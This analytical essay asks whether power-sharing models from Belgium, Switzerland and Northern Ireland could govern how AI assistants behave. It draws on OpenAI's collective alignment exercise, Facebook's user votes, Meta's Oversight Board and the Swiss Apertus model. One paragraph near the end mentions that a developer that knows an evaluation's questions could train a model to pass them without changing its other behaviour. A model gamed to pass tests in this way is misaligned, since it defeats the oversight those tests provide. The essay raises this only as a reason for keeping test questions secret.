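All developers have a commercial interest in how their models behave. One of the three goals OpenAI set for the Model Spec in March 2026 was to maintain its "license to operate", which gives it a reason to avoid answers that would anger regulators or the public. In the same document, OpenAI promises not to optimize answers for revenue, or for time on its site that doesn't benefit users. The promise reduces the conflict of interest, but outsiders would struggle to check whether OpenAI keeps it.

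Owners can also have political interests. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares how Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July responded to the same political conversations. Elon Musk's company xAI makes both models. The newer version differed in which users it answered and what it told them. The change was in line with Musk's public statements, though the data can't show what caused it. Nobody can repeat the February test, because Grok 3 is no longer available.

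A group that had reached an understanding with xAI about Grok 3 would have seen the model's behavior change within five months, and would have had trouble proving the change unless it had kept its own records. In Northern Ireland, by contrast, everyone knew when Britain had suspended the joint government.

### OpenAI's public consultation of 2025

The best-documented example of a developer choosing among the public's wishes is OpenAI's 2025 exercise, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). The company recruited about 1,000 people who could read English, from 19 countries, with around a third living in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot on matters where people might reasonably disagree. For each request, they ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking.

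OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the existing Model Spec and looked for places where the participants disagreed with the model. The participants did not read the Spec or propose changes to it. They agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

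Some of the 80 percent agreement may be with the model's earlier training rather than with the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the Spec.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a reasoning model suggested changes to the Spec and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the participants' explanations and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the explanations supported the drafts. The researcher noticed, for example, that people wanted a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

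#### What OpenAI accepted and declined

Internal reviewers then decided which proposals to adopt. They weighed the participants' preferences against OpenAI's safety policy, planned changes to its products and practical limits. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarizes the main results:

| What participants wanted | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Political content for a broad or unspecified audience | Clarified that its models may write it, whatever the topic |
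| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Declined, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Postponed a change until it had done more research and product work |

OpenAI had a good reason for its decision on tailored political content. The participants had judged one conversation at a time, and someone who sees no harm in a single tailored message may not have thought about a campaign that sends millions. But OpenAI considered this argument internally, without giving the participants a chance to respond.

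Belgium's language groups have a better procedure for such cases. Schneckener explains that if three quarters of a group's members of parliament sign a motion against a bill, parliament stops work on it and the cabinet has 30 days to propose a compromise. The groups hardly ever use this "alarm bell", but its existence encourages them to settle disputes early. A developer could adopt a similar rule without giving up the final decision. An objection from a recognized community would delay a change for 30 days, and the developer would have to publish a reply.

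#### What happened to minority views

OpenAI chose to work on preferences shared across the whole group of participants, so a wish that mattered only to a minority had little chance of becoming a proposal. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later project with the same data, illustrates the difficulty. It includes a full list of the participants' criteria for good answers to 986 requests, some of which conflict, and a short list of up to four highly rated and compatible criteria for each request.

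One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full list includes one criterion for providing relevant Islamic context and another for leaving out moral or religious commentary unless the user wants it. The short list includes neither, though it has a criterion on gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short list often reflects the dominant views among participants. They present both lists as research data, not OpenAI policy, but a developer that negotiated from such a short list could overlook a religious minority's request before the talks began.

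*Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) criticizes Anthropic for adopting only one principle from its 2023 exercise, even though the company acknowledged that the public's principles overlapped little with its own. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that leading developers have explored democratic methods but have not meaningfully adopted them. It also lists difficulties in earlier OpenAI-funded experiments, including frequent shifts in public opinion and trouble combining views on polarizing issues. Giving participants more power would not remove those difficulties.

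### When Facebook let its users vote

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms of service, and many people feared that it was claiming permanent rights to their photos and messages. After protests, the company withdrew the change and promised to let users vote on any future change that drew more than 7,000 comments. The result would bind Facebook if at least 30 percent of its active users took part.

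None of Facebook's user votes came close to the turnout of about 30 percent needed to make a result binding. The highest turnout was about 0.3 percent, in April 2009. In June 2012 about 343,000 people voted, most of them against a new privacy policy, and Facebook adopted it anyway. That December it asked users whether to abolish the votes. About 669,000 people took part and 88 percent of them wanted to keep the system, but Facebook had around a billion users, so a binding result would have required about 300 million votes, and the company abolished the system.

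The low turnout suggests that few people will spend time on a company's rules, even when they use its product every day. It is weaker evidence of whether they were content, since many probably did not know about the vote or saw no chance of reaching the threshold.

The threshold also did not protect minorities. Every user in India and Brazil could have voted against a change in 2012 without binding the company, because the two countries together had far fewer than 300 million users. In Belgium, by contrast, the alarm bell depends only on the votes of the group that objects. A developer that wanted to protect groups would have to count support within each group.

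### How much power have companies given up?

The framework in *Democratic AI is Possible* makes it easier to compare these arrangements. Its six levels describe how much of a decision a company has handed over to a democratic process:

| Level | What the democratic process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the company decides alone | A rule that staff write without consulting the public |
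| 1 | Informs the company's decision | Anthropic's 2023 exercise, OpenAI's 2025 exercise, Meta's community forums |
| 2 | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the company changes or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance | Anthropic's exercise, if the company had set its criteria for accepting principles beforehand |
| 3 | Makes a decision that binds the company | Anthropic's exercise, if the company had promised to adopt the result |
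| 4 | Makes binding decisions that start automatically under set conditions | Meta's Oversight Board, when it rules on individual posts |
| 5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes | A system in which the public could change the voting rules themselves |

The level given to OpenAI's exercise is inferred from how the company ran it. Facebook's votes are harder to place. Under the rules they were close to level 4, because enough comments triggered a vote that could bind the company, but the threshold for a binding result was too high to reach, so in practice they were at level 1. They were never at level 5, so Facebook could abolish them against the wishes of most of those who voted.

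The Oversight Board is an independent body that hears appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta must follow its rulings on individual posts but not its advice on general policy, so *Democratic AI is Possible* places that advice at level 1. The paper adds that Meta did not design the board to be democratically representative. Setting norms for AI means setting general rules, and even the board can only advise on rules of that kind.

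A higher level doesn't always mean better decisions. If participants are badly informed or unrepresentative, a company that binds itself to their decision may make things worse. The levels also measure how much power passes from the company to the public, not how groups then share it. A worldwide majority vote with no veto for minorities could reach level 4, but a small religious community might be better off with a level 1 process that took its objections seriously.

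### Is it enough that users can leave?

Most users of ChatGPT or Claude can switch to another chatbot if they dislike its rules. *Democratic AI is Possible* accepts that individuals should make most choices about AI for themselves. But it adds that switching is harder when a company has built a model into a phone, an office program or a school's software, and that some decisions affect people who don't use the product and so can't avoid the effects by switching.

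The threat of leaving also favors large groups. Suppose that 2 percent of a developer's customers will leave if it keeps a rule, and 5 percent will leave if it drops the rule. If all customers pay the same, the developer loses less revenue by keeping the rule. If the 2 percent each pay three times as much as the others, the developer loses less by dropping the rule. Leaving therefore works like a vote weighted by spending, and a small, poor community has the least influence.

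Users who protest can win concessions that they would not get by quietly leaving, but they can't make the developer keep them. The protesters of 2025 got GPT-4o back for only six months.

#### Open-weight models

An open-weight model gives a community more independence. Its developer publishes the settings the model learned in training, known as weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run the model and train it further. A religious school network could adapt one to its own teaching, and the developer could not undo the changes. This is closer to how Dutch Catholics ran their schools than adjusting settings in a developer's product would be.

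The community would still need money, computers and people who know how to train a model. It would also depend on the developer to publish the next version, because few communities could afford to build one from scratch. And an open-weight model gives the community no say over the models everyone else uses, so it can't settle disputes like the one over pictures mocking the Prophet.

### Can a developer bind itself?

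As part of the settlement that restored the joint government in 2007, Parliament repealed the law that had allowed British ministers to suspend it in February 2000. Parliament could pass a similar law again, but it would have to do so openly and explain why. A limit on an authority can therefore be useful even if the authority can later remove it.

Developers could accept similar limits. They might promise to give notice before changing certain rules, or to adopt the result of a public process unless it was illegal or technically impossible. *Democratic AI is Possible* suggests that a company could also bind itself for a trial period, such as two years, so a bad decision would not be permanent. A contract with a church or a school network would be stronger than a public promise, because a court could enforce it.

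Meta's experience shows a limit of partial commitments. The company put money for the Oversight Board into a separate trust and has to follow the board's rulings on posts, but it kept the power to rewrite the rules the board applies. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking program in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticized Meta for making the changes hastily and departing from its usual procedure.

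Anthropic has constrained itself in a different way, by setting up a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose some of its directors. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change this arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trust may weaken investors' influence, which helps with the problem of the developer's own interests. But the trustees don't represent groups of users, so the trust brings those groups no closer to a share in decisions.

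### Governments above the developer

A government can overrule a developer, so the developer does not always have the last word. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now use its powers under the EU's AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the European market. The Commission can also fine the models' providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

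The European Commission's existing powers mainly serve to enforce rules on safety, copyright and transparency. A developer can comply with all of these rules and still decide for itself how its model discusses abortion or blasphemy. European law could make it easier for groups to bargain, for example by requiring developers to consult religious bodies before changing certain defaults, but the Commission's existing powers don't give groups a role in these decisions.

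*Democratic AI is Possible* gives several reasons not to leave everything to governments. Developers know their own models better and can act faster, AI crosses borders, and some governments are undemocratic. Companies could also try new ways of making decisions before governments adopt them. These are good arguments for involving developers, but they don't show that developers should have the final say.

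European rules can also affect users who never had a vote in Europe, because companies sometimes find it cheaper to apply them worldwide than to run different systems in different places. Mei and Broyde argue that this doesn't show that the rest of the world accepts European values. They point out that Meta earns about a quarter of its revenue in Europe and was fined €1.2 billion in 2023 for unlawful data transfers, so it has good financial reasons to obey. For a user in India, a European regulator is an outside authority, much as the guarantor powers were for Cypriots, though the regulator has less interest in taking sides.

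Some governments take sides on what AI models tell people. In July 2025, President Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. The order covers only government purchases, so companies can still offer other models to the public. China's 2023 rules go much further, requiring generative AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values". A Tibetan Buddhist who objects to a Chinese chatbot's account of the Dalai Lama would gain little by persuading the developer, who is not allowed to change it.

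## In which AI settings would the conditions come closest to holding?

A publicly funded model for a single country comes closest, because the country may already have the shared loyalty and habits of compromise that AI users worldwide lack. Switzerland has such a model, Apertus, but researchers at two universities decide how it behaves, rather than the country's language communities negotiating over it. A council of religious organizations that dealt only with questions about religion would also fit the conditions better than a commercial assistant's worldwide default, mainly because it would have recognizable groups and a narrow subject.

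### Who governs Apertus?

ETH Zurich, EPFL in Lausanne and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025 and version 1.5 in 2026. They publish its weights, training data and code under a license that lets anyone adapt it. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents without a commercial provider, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* (2026).

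The two universities run the project through a joint institute. According to the ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*, researchers from each university hold equal numbers of places on the institute's supervisory, management and research bodies. This resembles Belgium's equal numbers of ministers, since Zurich is German-speaking and Lausanne is French-speaking. But the places are divided by university rather than by language, and none are reserved for Italian or Romansh speakers.

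The ETH Board supervises both universities and gave the Swiss AI Initiative, the research program behind Apertus, 20 million francs for 2025 to 2028. The federal government appoints the board, and Switzerland's largest parties normally share that government, so Swiss power-sharing extends to Apertus, but only indirectly. The Swiss Science Council's *synergise.strategise.realise* (2026) reports a perception that the initiative benefits the board's own institutions more than the country.

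#### The Swiss AI Charter

*Apertus* (2025), the model's technical report, describes a Swiss AI Charter of 11 articles that the team wrote for questions on which people's values differ. The articles cover topics such as preventing harm, resolving value conflicts and keeping humans in control, and they draw on Swiss traditions such as neutrality and federalism. The team asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each article. An average of 97.3 percent of those who took a side said yes. Including neutral answers in the total lowers the average to about 91 percent.

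The principles are so general that few people would reject them, and the sample was small, with about 143 people passing an attention check. If they matched the population, they included about 11 Italian-speakers and probably no more than one Romansh-speaker, too few to reveal a disagreement between language communities. Respondents also ranked the articles on value conflicts and collective decisions among the less important, and cared most about verified facts and sound reasoning, which groups don't need to negotiate.

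The researchers used Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to identify controversial requests. It matched human labels 73 percent of the time, and the volunteers agreed unanimously on only 52 percent of the requests. The same model then scored possible answers to the controversial requests against the Charter, from 1 to 9, and the team trained Apertus to prefer the higher-scoring ones. So even if the language communities had negotiated the Charter, a foreign company's model would have determined when it applied and what it meant in practice.

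The team plans to open the Charter to other institutions and communities. In May 2026, however, *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* (Schlag, 2026) still described it as "our current view". Imanol Schlag, who co-leads the project, also said that several open-weight models now judge answers against the Charter, without direct human feedback. He argued that Switzerland should train its own models because "whoever trains the model decides its values and refusals". By that reasoning, the two universities hold the same power over a resident of Ticino who uses their model.

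A small community can still do well without a veto. Romansh has about 60,000 speakers, and the researchers prepared nearly 47,000 training examples covering six written varieties of the language. But this depended on the researchers' goodwill, and Romansh speakers could not insist on it if the researchers' priorities changed.

### A hypothetical religious council

The third setting is hypothetical, because no standing body of religious organizations sets rules for AI assistants. In it, nine organizations form a council, one each for Catholics, Orthodox Christians, Protestants, Sunni Muslims, Shia Muslims, Hindus, Buddhists, Jews and people without a religion. Each organization writes the account that assistants give of its own teaching, and together they set common rules, such as whether an assistant may write jokes about sacred figures.

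Weyl (2022), in *Why I Am a Pluralist*, gives some reason to think that such a council could work. Weyl, an economist, co-founded RadicalxChange, which promotes new forms of collective decision-making. He observes that most successful religions have reached an understanding with other faiths, especially on ethics and politics, while keeping their own commitments. But these understandings mostly let each religion follow its own rules, while a rule on jokes would bind them all.

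The council would also have a conflict of interest on some questions. If a user asks an assistant how to leave a strict religious community, every religious organization has a reason to prefer a discouraging answer, and people who have left such communities have no seat on the council.

### The three settings compared

The table marks a condition as met if it is present in that setting and Lijphart's reason for thinking it helps also applies there. A condition is partly met if only one of these is true, or if the answer depends on how people are grouped. Leadership and final authority are not on Lijphart's list, but the other conditions help little without them. The marks are inferences from the evidence on AI users and developers, and those for the council are guesses because it does not exist.

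| Condition | Worldwide default of a commercial assistant | Apertus in Switzerland | Religious council (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No majority segment | Partly met: none by religion or country, but one in the 2023 American exercise | Unmet: just over 60% speak German | Met: no religion has more than 29% of the world's people |
| 2. Segments of similar size | Partly met: the largest religions are similar, but countries are not | Unmet: about 23% speak French and 8% Italian | Partly met: Catholics and Sunnis are numerous, Jews few |
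| 3. Few segments | Partly met: few large religions, many countries | Met: four language communities | Partly met: nine seats |
| 4. Small population | Unmet: over a billion people use AI | Partly met: nine million people, but questions about the whole world | Partly met: billions of followers, but few negotiators and one subject |
| 5. External threats | Unmet: people fear different things | Partly met: foreign control of AI worries some | Partly met: all could fear misrepresentation |
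| 6. Overarching loyalties | Unmet: no sign of a strong shared attachment | Met: most citizens feel Swiss | Unmet: no strong attachment across religions |
| 7. Socioeconomic equality | Unmet: AI use rises with income | Partly met: high living standards, but lower wages in Ticino | Partly met: large religions have rich and poor members, but organizations' means differ |
| 8. Geographical concentration | Unmet: most groups live worldwide | Met: most language communities have their own cantons | Partly met: scattered followers, but each body handles its own teaching |
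| 9. Traditions of accommodation | Unmet: no earlier settlement | Met: rival parties have long governed together | Partly met: joint statements, but no hard bargains |
| Leaders who can bargain | Unmet: nobody speaks for users | Partly met: elected leaders exist, but have no role in Apertus | Partly met: only some religions have recognized heads |
| Acceptable final authority | Partly met: the company can overrule users, but they can leave | Partly met: two universities decide, but anyone can adapt the model | Partly met: developers could ignore the council, but it could withdraw its approval |

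Adding up the marks would be misleading because a total treats all conditions as equally important. Critics raised this objection when Lijphart added up his. A total would also let Switzerland's small population make up for no language community having a negotiator.

Switzerland fails the condition on majorities, one of the two that Lijphart ranks highest, yet its groups have shared power for generations. One explanation is that religion and canton divide German-speakers, so they rarely act as a single majority. Lijphart made a similar argument about Hindus in India. Brian Barry, as Butenschøn recounts, doubts that Switzerland is a plural society at all, because its political parties do not clearly follow its social divisions.

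If Barry is right, Switzerland comes closest to meeting the conditions partly because it has little need for power-sharing. Apertus might also have little need for it. In November 2025, the EPFL AI Center held a citizens' assembly on AI, with a survey of 734 people and four days of discussion among 40. In the survey, 57 percent trusted universities to develop AI responsibly. People who trust the universities may see no need for a veto over their decisions. But both the survey and the assembly covered only French-speaking Switzerland, so they cannot show whether the language communities want different things from a model.

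Apertus also has users outside Switzerland. Schlag reported more than 2.7 million downloads by May 2026. Foreign users would have no say in a Swiss settlement, though they could retrain their own copies if they disliked it.

### Would the 1977 list change the comparison?

The three settings rank in the same order on Lijphart's older list, from 1977, but the lack of organizations becomes a more prominent problem. Lijphart wanted each segment to have its own party, because party leaders then have the authority to negotiate for it. He also wanted the parties together to cover all the main divisions in society, which Knappskog explains makes compromise part of the parties' ordinary work. The table covers the conditions that differ from the 1985 list.

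| 1977 condition | Commercial assistant | Apertus | Religious council (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of power in numbers, wealth and culture | Unmet: rich countries, above all the United States, dominate | Partly met: German-speakers predominate, but religion and canton divide them | Partly met: several large religions, but very unequal organizations |
| A party for each segment | Unmet: users have no parties | Partly met: many parties, but most cross language lines | Partly met: organizations could take the place of parties |
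| Parties that cover all main divisions | Unmet: users have no parties | Partly met: parties cover class and religion better than language | Unmet: no seats for political or national divisions |
| Cross-cutting divisions | Met: country, religion and education divide users differently | Met: both large language communities include Catholics and Protestants | Met: each religion has liberal and conservative members |

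Cross-cutting divisions count in the commercial assistant's favor, but it loses its best results from the 1985 list. Having religious groups of similar size matters less when the condition also covers wealth and cultural influence, because Americans have a large advantage in both. Cross-cutting divisions also help the council somewhat, since conservative Catholics and conservative Muslims may agree on sexual ethics. But if Pappalardo is right that such divisions weaken leaders, they would also make it harder for the Catholic delegate to speak for all Catholics.

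### Which gaps could rules close?

Lijphart treated the conditions as background facts, but people could create close substitutes for some of them. A rule can define who belongs to a group and set how long its delegates serve, although it can't make Hindus and Muslims loyal to one another.

Registration would help show how many Catholics or Muslims use a given assistant, which nobody now knows. South Tyrol's residents declare a language group, and the province uses those declarations to allocate most public jobs. AI users could register with an organization, which would then receive seats in proportion to its members. The risk to privacy would be serious, because a leaked list of people's religions would embarrass some users and endanger others. Several countries punish people for leaving Islam. Registration would also leave out people who distrust organizations, and it would give every organization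 a reason to inflate its numbers. In South Tyrol, even people who feel they belong to none of the groups have to align themselves with one to compete for a reserved job.

Fixed terms would give delegates time to bargain. A delegate with a four-year term can accept a loss on one rule this year in return for a gain next year, because rivals cannot remove the delegate right away. But AI models change so quickly that a delegate chosen for views on written answers might spend most of the term setting rules for agents that act on their own. Followers would also have to wait years to replace a delegate who ignored them. If the rules fixed each group's share of seats as well as its delegates' terms, the shares could become as outdated as Lebanon's did after the 1932 census. A new count before each term would avoid this, but the groups would regularly fight over the numbers.

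Limiting vetoes to a short list of subjects would make deadlock less likely. If each of the council's nine organizations independently blocked one proposal in ten, about 39 percent of proposals would pass under a veto that covered everything. If the veto covered only a fifth of proposals and the rest all passed, about 88 percent would pass. Belgium similarly requires special majorities for bills that affect the language communities' powers but not for ordinary bills.

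Groups lose protection on everything outside the list, and they will fight over what belongs on it. A Catholic delegate could say that advice on abortion concerns religious teaching, while the delegate for people without a religion could call it medical advice. Whoever settles that dispute gains much of the power that the list was supposed to limit. A list also goes out of date. A council that wrote one in 2022 would probably have left out chatbots that claim to speak as Jesus.

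A binding promise from the developer, such as a two-year contract to follow the council's agreements, would make negotiation worthwhile. But the contract would protect bad rules from sudden change as well as good ones. It would also bind users whom none of the nine organizations represent, and a developer could choose to sign only with organizations that were easy to satisfy.

A promise about a rule's text would also be worth little if training did not produce the behavior the rule described. The contract would therefore need to require the model to answer test questions acceptably before each release. The council would need to keep some of the questions secret, because a developer that knew them in advance could train the model to pass without changing its other answers. The council would also need to pay people to judge the results, which the richer organizations could afford more easily.

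### Should the rules name the groups?

Most of these designs require deciding whether the rules should name the groups. In corporate power-sharing, the rules name the groups and give them seats or vetoes, as Belgium does for its language communities and Lebanon for its religious ones. In liberal power-sharing, the rules reward any group that wins enough support. For example, from 1993 to 1995, South Africa's constitutional rules let every party above a 5 percent threshold join the government, whether the party was ethnic or not.

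The religious council is corporate because its rules name nine groups. A liberal version would let any organization compete for users' votes and give a seat to each one that passed a threshold. An alliance of religious conservatives or a women's movement with members from several religions could then win a seat. Moulin's proportional veto goes further because it doesn't need organizations.

#### What happened in 138 countries

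Juon and Bochsler, in *The two faces of power-sharing*, compare how corporate and liberal power-sharing affect democracy. They scored the constitutions of 138 ethnically diverse countries from 1945 to 2016, for a total of 6,527 country-years. Quotas and vetoes for named groups raised a country's corporate score. Proportional elections, low thresholds for joining the government, and requirements for more than a simple majority to pass laws raised its liberal score. Both scores run from 0 to 1 and exclude segmental autonomy, which earlier research had found to work differently.

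Juon and Bochsler measured democracy in two ways, also from 0 to 1. One covers only whether elections were free and fair. The other is an adjusted version of Polity IV, a widely used index that also covers limits on the chief executive. They compared each country with itself over time, so permanent differences between countries could not produce the result. They also accounted for changes in income, population, oil and gas exports, and recent wars.

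A 0.1 increase in a country's liberal score was associated with a rise of about 0.10 on the election measure and 0.08 on the Polity measure. The same increase in the corporate score was associated with a fall of about 0.03 on the election measure and no clear change on the Polity measure. When Juon and Bochsler combined the two types, power-sharing appeared to help democracy overall, which hid the difference between them.

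A country might adopt liberal rules because it is already becoming more democratic. To test for this, Juon and Bochsler looked at rules from up to ten years earlier, and at rules that countries had probably adopted under the influence of neighbors, mediators or foreign troops. The liberal type still did better. The results for the corporate type were less stable. Its negative effect disappeared when they looked at year-to-year changes in democracy, and its effect on the Polity measure became positive when they compared similar countries. The study is therefore better evidence that liberal rules help than that corporate rules do harm.

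The scores measure constitutional rules, which can differ from practice. Cyprus has one of the highest corporate scores throughout 1960 to 2016, although the Turkish side left the government in 1963. Belgium has had an even higher score since 1993 and is plainly a democracy. Switzerland combines the two types, scoring 0.56 on corporate rules and about 0.46 on liberal ones.

Iraq's 2005 constitution has one of the highest liberal scores, about 0.79, and no corporate element, yet the country has been in turmoil since. *Iraq's Constitution of 2005* traces the country's problems partly to the combination of liberal power-sharing with temporary arrangements. Farag and colleagues also found successes and failures under both liberal and corporate power-sharing, though they counted articles about many kinds of effects, while Juon and Bochsler measured only democracy.

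The biggest difficulty in applying liberal power-sharing to AI is that it works through elections. Voters in South Africa could form a new party and expect it to win seats. Users of a commercial assistant have no regular vote in which a new group could show how much support it has, and Facebook's experience suggests that few would take part if they did. A liberal system with a 5 percent threshold would also shut out small groups such as Jews, who would never reach it on their own, whereas a corporate rule can reserve a seat for them.

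### Can the groups change?

Naming groups may harden the divisions between them. Juon and Bochsler point out that corporate rules treat people politically as members of their group and leave outsiders little choice but to seek radical change. Bosnia reserves its three-member presidency for Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Bosnia had discriminated against two citizens, one Roma and one Jewish, by barring them from running for president. In the imagined council, Sikhs would be in a similar position.

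Butenschøn adds that a segment can govern itself only if it is well organized, and that organizing it tends to deepen the division and mobilize its members. The political scientist Eric Nordlinger left segmental autonomy out of his own model of conflict management for a similar reason. AI users might be especially susceptible because few now see a chatbot's answers as a conflict between religions. To win and keep seats on a council created to settle religious disputes over AI, organizations would have to persuade their followers that the rules threatened them as Catholics or as Muslims, which could start new disputes.

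Weyl agrees with Lijphart that groups matter in their own right and should govern what mainly concerns them. But he objects that consociational thinkers often treat the groups as static. He wants the list of recognized groups to change as new ones become important, and he wants institutions to encourage new ties between people. He would give more weight to proposals that dissimilar groups support, instead of giving each historical group a veto.

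One method he discusses builds on quadratic voting, in which people spend credits to support proposals. A proposal's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of what each person spent. If four people spend one credit each, the total is 4² = 16. Each person contributes one point, and each of the six pairs adds two. A modified version reduces the points from pairs who are socially close. If it removed the points from pairs who share a religion, four Catholics would produce a total of 4, while two Catholics and two Muslims would produce 12.

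This gives people a reason to look for allies outside their own group, and nobody has to set a permanent list of groups. But someone still has to decide who counts as close to whom. That takes sensitive information about people's relationships, and friends could hide their ties to gain more weight. Weyl replies that groups would also have a reason to show their unity, because united groups would receive more self-rule. He is more concerned that people will not accept a system they can't understand. If a majority outvotes a Muslim on pictures of the Prophet, he can at least see why he lost. The loss may be harder to accept if it depended on a formula that gave some of his allies less weight because they were his friends.

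The method also offers less protection than Lijphart's veto, which exists to let one group block a rule that the others support. If Christians, Hindus and atheists all support a rule that Muslims reject, the supporters' diversity raises the rule's total.
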